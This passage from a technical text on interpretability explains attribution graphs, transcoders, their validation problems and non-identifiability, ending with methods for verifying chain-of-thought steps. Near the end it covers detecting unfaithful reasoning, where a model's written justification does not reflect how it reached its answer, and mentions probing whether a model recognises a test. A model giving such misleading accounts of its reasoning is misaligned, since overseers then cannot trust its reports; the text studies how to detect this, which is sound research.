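Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The same doubt arose with the octagon problem, where the verbaliser's descriptions were not enough to resolve it.

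The researchers read the passages that activated each feature in the graph and grouped related features into what they call supernodes. A "Dallas" group promoted a "Texas" group. Features for the word "capital" promoted a group that makes the model name a capital city. "Texas" and "capital" together led to features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model took the two steps but also used a shortcut.

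Patching from a prompt about Oakland would not have revealed the features that make the model name a capital, because the answer to both prompts is a capital. The graph includes those features because it accounts for the whole output.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers fixed the groups and labels and then tested each group in Claude itself. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the features for saying "Austin", but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. The model then answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left "Texas" largely intact. When the researchers inhibited the group for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

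They then built a graph for the same question about Oakland. It had the same form, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "Sacramento" in place of "Austin". When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, but had to activate the new features more strongly when the replacement was not a US state.

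Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the California swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their strength in the Oakland run, at layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

Finding the same step in two unrelated models, with separately trained transcoders, is good evidence that models represent the state on the way to the answer. The swaps don't measure how much of the original answer came through that step and how much through the shortcut. The interventions were also much stronger than anything in a normal run. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong interventions because the selected features capture only part of the mechanism.

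Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is almost automatic. Edges and interventions use the same fixed weights, so the direct effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" was almost certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" includes the Dallas prompt because the method worked on it. The paper estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

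### Two routes to a sum

The graph for "36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku working on different parts of the answer in parallel. One set of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the sum. Near the end of the model, these signals combine to give 95. The graph shows no sign of the written method of carrying a digit.

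Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. The experiment supports two separate routes, but the exact wrong answers don't reliably show what each route computes.

### Size and labour

With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and about 2.8 million pairs of nodes. Influence runs only to later layers and never to earlier positions, so some pairs cannot have an edge, but Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges even for short prompts. With their default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

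The loss is roughly 20 per cent of the graph's completeness. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Unlike the replacement score, which counts only unbroken paths back to the prompt, completeness gives partial credit for broken ones. On the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37).

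The results for one prompt about an invented acronym show how the choice of limit affects the graph:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person still has to interpret them. This takes an experienced reader about two hours per prompt, according to a video discussion on Neuronpedia cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026).

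Researchers spend much of that time grouping features. The 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its active features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or capitalisations. The researchers treated the three as one because only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt. In a prompt about capitalisation, the same grouping would have hidden the relevant differences. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step by clustering features, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

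Labels can also be wrong in ways that a reader would not notice. For arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that a feature they had thought was for any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had mislabeled it because the passages that activated it tended to continue with a 5. An investigator cannot check every possible case for a feature labeled "harmful request".

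### Open tools

Anthropic did not release its own software for training transcoders, but outsiders can build graphs with existing transcoders using circuit-tracer, the library from Hanna and colleagues that WASD used to rank neurons. Given a prompt, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95 per cent of the probability. It can also prune the graph, display it and run interventions on the features.

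The library has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open work. It loads most of the transcoder weights from disk only when it uses them, because they often take up far more space than the model. Gemma-2 2B fits on a free cloud GPU, and users can get graphs for this model and Qwen3 4B on Neuronpedia without programming. The larger Qwen3 models have only per-layer transcoders, so their graphs will tend to have longer paths. The number of active features grows with prompt length, and users may have to limit how many nodes the library traces.

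If a model has no transcoder, the investigator has to train one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million cross-layer features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for this training. Draye, Palit and colleagues trained about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens of text in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

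Storage is a large part of the resources needed, because training uses the inputs and outputs of every MLP. Compression reduced the saved activations for that run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, though rounding them to 8 bits introduced a 12.5 per cent error. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2. Scores for different models and prompts aren't directly comparable, so these figures don't mean the features are better than Anthropic's.

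### Grouping features automatically

Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping by checking how each feature behaves on a few related prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model writes four or five short texts about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then sort the features by where they activate. If a feature always peaks on the word "Texas", the rules name it "Texas". Another feature in the Dallas graph peaks on "is". On the other texts, it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before the word "capital". The rules therefore label it as a feature that promotes saying "capital", although its peak in the Dallas graph alone might suggest that it detects the verb.

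The graph for Gemma-2-2B contained 1,182 features after initial filtering. The rules placed 458 of them in eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had annotated a graph for the same prompt on Neuronpedia, using 21 features in five groups, which scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The automatic version covers more of the computation, but its groups are far larger, and checking them would require inspecting hundreds of features. Processing one prompt took 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU.

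To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, as in the swap from Texas to California, then checked whether the model switched to the second state's capital. With Texas as the new state and each of the other 49 as the original, the swap succeeded in 40 cases with the automatic groups and in 38 with the human ones. The human annotation supplied only the Texas features, because nobody had annotated the other graphs. Randomly chosen features from the same layers never worked. The most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to meaning, worked in at most six cases.

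They extended the test to all 2,450 pairs of states and to three other kinds of question:

| Question | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

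A swap counted as a success if the first part of the right name appeared in the model's continuation. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random features, so the search does not explain the gap. But the combinations could include features that directly promote the new answer, and strengthening those would favour "Sacramento" even if the model never represented California. A successful swap is therefore better evidence for the labels than for the path between the groups. Birardi and Paulo tested only four kinds of question, all with the same two-step form.

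### Pruning before labelling

Automatic labelling costs money for every feature, so *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) first selects the important features and has a language model describe only those. It applies attribution patching to transcoder features, so it needs a contrast prompt, unlike an ordinary attribution graph.

Ranking features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, like the two heads in the AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore retest each feature near the cutoff together with eight features that have already qualified, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For example, if two features each restore 0.1 of the output alone and 0.5 together, the pair has a bonus of 0.3, which moves the borderline feature up the ranking.

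On the sentences about two people, 50 features chosen this way reproduced the output about as well as 75 chosen by a baseline method, so an investigator would have a third fewer features to label. But those 50 features explain only about a third of the effect. They recovered 30 per cent of the logit difference between the two names in Llama-3.2-1B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Using 200 features raised these figures to 43 and 55 per cent.

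### Choosing where the graph ends

A graph normally ends at the logit of one token, but the investigator may want to explain something else. The library from Hanna and colleagues can also trace the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", which restores the contrast between target and foil.

The same calculation can end at a linear probe. Computing an edge requires only a direction that reads the residual stream at some layer and position, and a probe's weights provide one. If $p$ is the probe's direction, each earlier node contributes its activation times the part of its output that reaches that position along $p$. These contributions add up to the probe's score, apart from constants. Suppose a probe for whether the model recognises a test gives a high score halfway through a transcript. A graph ending at the probe could trace that score back to the words in the prompt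 that raised it, even though no single output token expresses the recognition.

Such a graph explains only the probe's score and leaves out whatever happens in later layers. To connect the score to a reply, the investigator also has to change the state along the probe's direction and check whether the reply changes.

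## Checking whether the graph matches the model

The error terms in the local replacement model guarantee that it matches the original model on the recorded prompt, so this match is no evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation. At $x = 1$, the line $2x - 1$ has the same value and slope as the curve $x^2$, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. To learn whether the replacement model works like the original, researchers have to perturb both from the recorded run and compare the results.

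### Scores calculated from the graph

The replacement score, which was 0.75 for the Dallas graph, counts only unbroken paths back to the prompt. The completeness score looks at each node's inputs separately. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors and $I_t$ is the node's influence on the output, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

The sum covers the features and the output itself, whose influence counts as 1. In the Dallas graph, errors supply 0.1 of the input to "Austin", 0.25 of the input to "Texas" and none of the input to "city". The completeness is therefore $(1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 1)/1.7$, or about 0.85.

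The two scores can differ widely when paths are long. In a chain of ten steps where errors supply a tenth of the input at each step, completeness is 0.90, but only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the influence reaches back to the prompt. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, so they can match cross-layer ones on completeness and still have a much lower replacement score.

Neither score involves changing anything in the original model. A transcoder that took a shortcut the model doesn't take would have shorter paths and could earn a higher replacement score. Good scores for the features themselves don't guarantee that the graph matches the model either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored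 close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The scores are also computed on the full or pruned graph, while readers usually see a much simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams because these often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

### Removing the error terms

A harder test is to run the replacement model without error terms or saved attention weights. The match of about 50 per cent reported earlier for the 18-layer research model comes from this test. One bad reconstruction anywhere in the network can change the output, but the result still shows that the features alone often aren't enough to reproduce the original model's output. When the outputs do match, the replacement model may still have computed the answer differently.

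Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, with no outside standard for what counts as satisfying, and the estimate does not measure how well the graphs match the model.

### Perturbing the original model

Researchers test whether a graph describes the model's mechanism by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with what the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model has two main paths to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, and the other from Jordan's name to features about basketball. If the paths are separate, suppressing one should lower the "basketball" logit without much effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each path in turn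 and found this pattern both times.

Changing a cross-layer feature takes care because it writes to many layers. If a layer-1 feature writes to layers 2 and 3, adding the change at both layers could count it twice, because in the original model the layer-2 output also affects the layer-3 output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let only the later layers respond. In their case studies, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it more likely that the test will confirm the graph.

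They also ran broader tests that did not depend on picking a promising path. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured how far the output distribution moved. A feature's influence score predicted the size of this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. For pairs of features, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of switching the earlier one off. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 if the two orders are identical, was 0.72. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but a match in ranking doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right.

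The least favourable results came from making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. As the errors compounded over later layers, the replacement model's response gradually became less accurate in direction and could be badly wrong in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the replacement model can't.

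These tests held attention fixed in the original model too. To learn what the unrestricted model would do, an investigator has to repeat the intervention with attention free to change. Long chains also need more checking than short ones, because a graph that correctly predicts an effect one layer later may be wrong about the effect ten layers later.

### Error nodes with no causes

A path traced back from the output stops when it reaches an error node. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to the words that triggered them. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was unlike its training data. Investigators will often care most about unusual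 prompts, including deliberate attacks, and average scores on ordinary text are likely to overstate how well the graph matches the model on those prompts.

Training larger transcoders reduces the errors, but with diminishing returns. An investigator can also treat the error as one unlabelled component and remove or patch it in the original model. This would show whether the error affected the answer, but not what it represented. Applying a lens or a natural language autoencoder to the full state at that position might then suggest what the features missed.

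### Why the model attended there

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, models complete the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains edges from "Sally" features to the output, but it doesn't show that the heads attended to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt".

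Because of the same gap, a graph can omit an entire harder computation. When the model was asked which year World War II ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph traced the answer to features at the tokens following "(B)" but left out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand three features that appear to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but how attention used them remained partly conjecture.

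They propose a repair that splits both the query and the key into features. If features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $d_i$ make up most of the state at the current position, and features with strengths $b_j$ and directions $d'_j$ make up most of the state at an earlier one, the head's score before the softmax is approximately

$$s \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d'_j,$$

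where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features. Suppose that the second "Aunt" has a "current word is Aunt" feature with strength 2, and "Sally" has a "previous word was Aunt" feature with strength 3 and a "first name" feature with strength 1. If the head's weights for the two pairs are 1.5 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the pairs contribute 9 and 0.4. The head attended to "Sally" almost entirely because of the match on "Aunt". The softmax compares positions, so a full explanation also needs the scores at the other words.

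Anthropic followed this up later in 2025 with work on tracing attention through feature interactions. The main practical difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 235 active features at each of two positions, a single head could have up to 55,225. Several heads may also contribute to the same effect, in which case explaining any one of them alone could be misleading.

### Features that mattered by staying off

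The graph includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and questions with known answers suppress the features for "can't answer". If the model invents facts about someone it doesn't know, the investigator needs to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but those features won't appear in the graph for that reply.

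A contrast prompt can reveal suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. An investigator can add such features to the graph and calculate their incoming edges, including the negative ones. This works only if the investigator already has an idea of what might have been suppressed, whereas one of the main attractions of a graph is that it needs no hypothesis. The researchers also suggest looking for inactive features that would switch on if a single active one were removed, but they do not report testing this.

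### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders may also misrepresent a computation that they reconstruct perfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that the usual training penalty rewards these transcoders for replacing a chain of steps with several direct links from the input.

Their main example is a small network, built by hand, that computes "($a$ differs from $b$) and ($c$ differs from $d$)" for four true-or-false inputs. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible input combinations. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second, but reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. Four of the eight features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which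 the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph built from these features would show a lookup table, whereas the real network's second layer needs the results of the first, and cutting the connection between them breaks the network. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

The penalty on an active feature increases with the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, whereas four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore favors having an already active early feature write to later layers over activating new features there.

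The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while their per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B continuing the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and reversing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The same features were active on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

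Lange and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, and there are reasons for caution. A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for ordinary language. Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, so the per-layer graph could contain steps that the model doesn't perform. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests don't clearly favour either design. Both predicted the direction of the response about equally well, and errors grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer replacement models. But Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar omission in the cross-layer graph for the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph didn't show.

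One proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Lange and colleagues had not tested either systematically. Until someone does, a step that appears in the per-layer graph but not in the cross-layer one is worth testing by intervening in the original model.

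### Neurons and weight-sparse models

A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a trained substitute. In a standard MLP, with attention and normalisation fixed, a neuron's input is a linear sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the same edge calculation works. If the graph includes every neuron, there is no reconstruction error.

The drawback of a neuron graph is its size, since it could easily have thousands of important nodes per token instead of a few hundred. Ameisen and colleagues tried keeping only strongly active neurons, but both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed these neurons on measures of reconstruction and interpretability. The researchers still expect neuron graphs to be useful. Neurons are perhaps most useful for checking a short path, where an investigator can test whether the neurons that carry a feature's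 effect behave as the feature's label suggests.

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to read. Weight-sparse training sets most of the connection weights to zero, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs, and a researcher can follow them directly. Barez and colleagues class it among methods for making models interpretable by design. A circuit found in a weight-sparse model can suggest what to look for in an ordinary model, but it can't trace how the ordinary model produced a particular reply.

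### Two circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect set of checks may leave more than one explanation standing. Suppose a small network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has four hidden units, and it answers "yes" if the sum of the last two columns is above 0.5:

| Switch A | Switch B | "Either on" minus "both on" | "Only A on" plus "only B on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
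| Off | On | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 0 | 0 |

If an investigator keeps the "either" and "both" units and sets the others to zero, the network still gives every answer correctly. The same happens if the investigator keeps the "only A" and "only B" units instead. The two circuits have no units in common and describe different methods. Removing one pair at a time doesn't show which description is right, because each pair can substitute for the other.

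A single circuit can also have more than one description. "The switches differ" and "an odd number of switches are on" are equivalent for two switches but not for three. The network has only two, so no test on its inputs can distinguish the two descriptions.

Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025). According to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), they concluded that the field's own criteria do not necessarily pick out a unique explanation for a given behaviour.

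Two studies of addition in language models describe the computation differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark described numbers as points on a helix, while Ameisen and colleagues described features for final digits and rough sizes. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, since their features resemble high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. But some important features, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't fit the helix description. They also say their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

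Different circuits for one behaviour can reflect the same mechanism. Mahale cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept a task fixed but varied the statistics of its inputs. They found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. If this were generally true, disagreement between graphs would often be harmless, because the graphs would be different views of the same process.

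### How often two analysts would disagree

Mahale measured how much a conclusion about a circuit depends on choices that a competent analyst could reasonably make either way. The study used GPT-2 small and the standard sentences about two people, in which the model has to supply the right name. It varied seven choices:

- the objective used to find the circuit
- how to replace the components left out of it
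- the contrast prompts
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
- the threshold for including connections
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selected the prompts in the sample

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven objectives crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

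A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". "Distributed" and "sparse" refer to the size of the circuit. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late ones, for example, the flip rate would be $1 - (30+12)/90$, or 53 per cent.

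The actual flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5 per cent. With nine possible statements the rate could not have exceeded about 89 per cent. Agreeing on one choice in advance helped less than might be expected:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
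| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same replacement method | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Statement about layers only | 57.3% |
| Statement about layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

The last row shows that differences in circuit size cause much of the disagreement. The model has 32,491 connections. About a third of the circuits had 10 of them, and more than a quarter had 10,000. But analysts who agreed on the size would still have disagreed, in more than a quarter of cases, about where in the model the behaviour came from.

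The circuits differ too much to be different descriptions of the same mechanism. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, but two unrelated circuits that were each right 70 per cent of the time would match on 58 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015. This counts against the hopeful reading of Bayat Makou and colleagues' result, at least for these circuits.

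The circuits did contain real information. At equal sizes, their flip rate was 27.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits.

The headline figure has some weaknesses. More than half of the planned combinations produced no circuit, and the losses were very uneven, so one of the four metrics accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving analyses. The flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 per cent under different boundaries between the size categories, though. The results also cover only one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

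Mahale's circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs and describe average behaviour over many prompts. Attribution graphs use transcoder features and explain one output, so the 73.2 per cent is not an error rate for them. But graphs involve similar choices, including the transcoder, the pruning limit, the grouping of features and the layers to intervene on. An investigator can vary these and count how many versions support the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses produce the same statement. The loosest threshold tested was 80 per cent. As Mahale notes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a claim could pass this test and still be wrong, because analysts can consistently agree on something that isn't the cause.

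### A checklist for judging a graph

- Look for the replacement and completeness scores of the graph after pruning, and check whether the diagram leaves out more. There is no universal pass mark, so compare the scores with those of similar prompts traced with the same transcoder.
- Find the error nodes along the path that supports the conclusion. A good average score is little help if the one important feature gets most of its input from an error.
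- Ask whether the hard part of the task was choosing where to attend. For copying, looking something up in the prompt or answering a multiple-choice question, the graph needs a separate explanation of the attention scores.
- Build a second graph for a very similar prompt that gets a different answer, and look for features that are active in only one of the two.
- If the graph uses cross-layer features, compare it with a per-layer graph, and test any step that appears in only one of them.
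- Check that the researchers wrote down their predictions before intervening. The predictions should include an effect at least two steps away and something that ought to stay the same.
- Look for the strength and layers of each intervention, the results with randomly chosen features, and a repeat with attention free to change.
- Name the most plausible rival explanation and find a test on which the two would give different results. If there isn't one, report both.
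- Repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report how often the conclusion changes.
- Match the wording to the evidence. Suppressing a feature and changing the answer supports "this feature contributed to the answer". "This is how the model worked it out" also needs evidence for the links between the steps and for how much of the answer came through them.

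## Tracing reasoning text and agent decisions

An attribution graph explains one token, and a long answer contains hundreds. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so earlier computation affects a late token through the written text as well as through the activations. Suppose a model evaluates 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) step by step, multiplies too early, writes "98", and ends with 105 instead of 147. A graph for "105" would probably lead back to "98" and stop there, because the graph treats tokens the model wrote as inputs, just like the user's. To explain "98", an investigator needs another graph at the position just before it. At about two hours of reading per graph, explaining every token of a 500-token answer this way would take around 1,000 hours.

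The measured effect of an intervention also depends on whether the text is held fixed. Changing a state can affect later positions through attention, or it can change which token the software samples next. In a replay, every position receives the recorded token, so the effect cannot pass through the text. To include effects through the text, the investigator has to let the model write a new continuation, which introduces new random sampling. If the model runs as an agent, the continuation may also contain different tool calls, which return different data.

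### Finding faulty steps from their graphs

One way to avoid reading hundreds of graphs is to have a program sort them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graph of a reasoning step reveals that the step is wrong. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), first appeared in October 2025 and works as follows:

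1. Replace every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a per-layer transcoder. All the later analysis uses this modified model.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the written reasoning.
3. Prune the graph, for example to 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and summarise it as a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the probability and entropy of the output. Others describe the features' activations and influence, or the shape of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are connected.
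4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The researchers used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A program could check every step of the first two tasks. For GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial subset by hand. They compared CRV with ten methods based on output probabilities or hidden states:

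| Task | AUC, CRV | AUC, best other method | Correct steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

CRV ranked steps better than every other method on all three tasks, but the last column shows that it flags too many correct steps to be useful for detecting errors in practice. Only 0.2 per cent of the Boolean steps were wrong. Among 10,000 such steps, CRV would have to flag about 7,900 correct ones to catch 19 of the 20 errors. Zhao and colleagues also say that CRV takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, and present it as a research tool.

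The classifier seems to depend more on how strongly certain features respond than on how they are connected. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of the graph's shape lowered the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.88.

The signs of an error also differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions had 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together gave 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, about as good as training on each task separately, but only 0.65 on Boolean expressions. An investigator would therefore need labelled examples of the same kind of reasoning, which may not exist for an unusual incident.

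Zhao and colleagues also used the method to correct errors. In their test where the model answered 105 instead of 147, CRV flagged the step "7 * 14 = 98", and the graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. The researchers ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the right answer. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

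These two worked cases don't show how often such a repair would succeed. The multiplication case also leaves the original mistake partly unexplained. Only the unembedding step comes after the last layer, so a feature there can do little more than raise or lower the scores for the next token. Setting the feature to zero made the model less likely to start multiplying, and the new text then led to the right answer. To learn why the model was about to multiply too early, an investigator would have to trace what activated the feature.

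### Comparing the computation with the written reasoning

A reasoning text can be correct at every step without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect this with a system called CIE-Scorer. It gives one verdict on the whole text and does not identify the unfaithful steps. They tested it on FaithCoT-Bench, where people had labelled reasoning texts by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, looking mainly for two faults. In post-hoc reasoning, the text justifies an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps seem individually coherent but don't properly connect the question to the answer.

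Building an attribution graph for every token of a long text takes too much memory, so CIE-Scorer selects a few tokens in each sentence. It looks for tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have mattered. To measure the effect of a different token, it replaces the original, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. It then builds a small attribution graph from the selected tokens, and a neural network compresses this graph into a vector.

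Each sentence also gets another vector, which is the average of its tokens' hidden states at layer 15 and is meant to represent the written text. CIE-Scorer links the sentences into one network using the graph vectors and into another using the hidden-state vectors. The score $s$ is a distance between the two networks. It grows if matching sentences have different vectors or if the links between sentences differ. During training, each text contributes

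$$(1-y)\,s + y\max(0,\, m-s)$$

to the loss, where $y$ is 1 for a text labelled unfaithful and 0 for a faithful one. Training therefore pushes the score towards zero for faithful texts and above the margin $m$ for unfaithful ones.

CIE-Scorer classified 69 per cent of texts correctly on logic questions and 78 per cent on questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model that judged the texts using a list of criteria, without access to activations, scored 53 and 61 per cent. On the algebra and biomedical questions, CIE-Scorer scored 77 and 78 per cent, although two of the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which set. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four sets. On the logic questions, CIE-Scorer was only slightly ahead of the language model in F1, with 60.8 per cent against 59.4. F1 combines the share of unfaithful texts found with the share of flags that were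 right.

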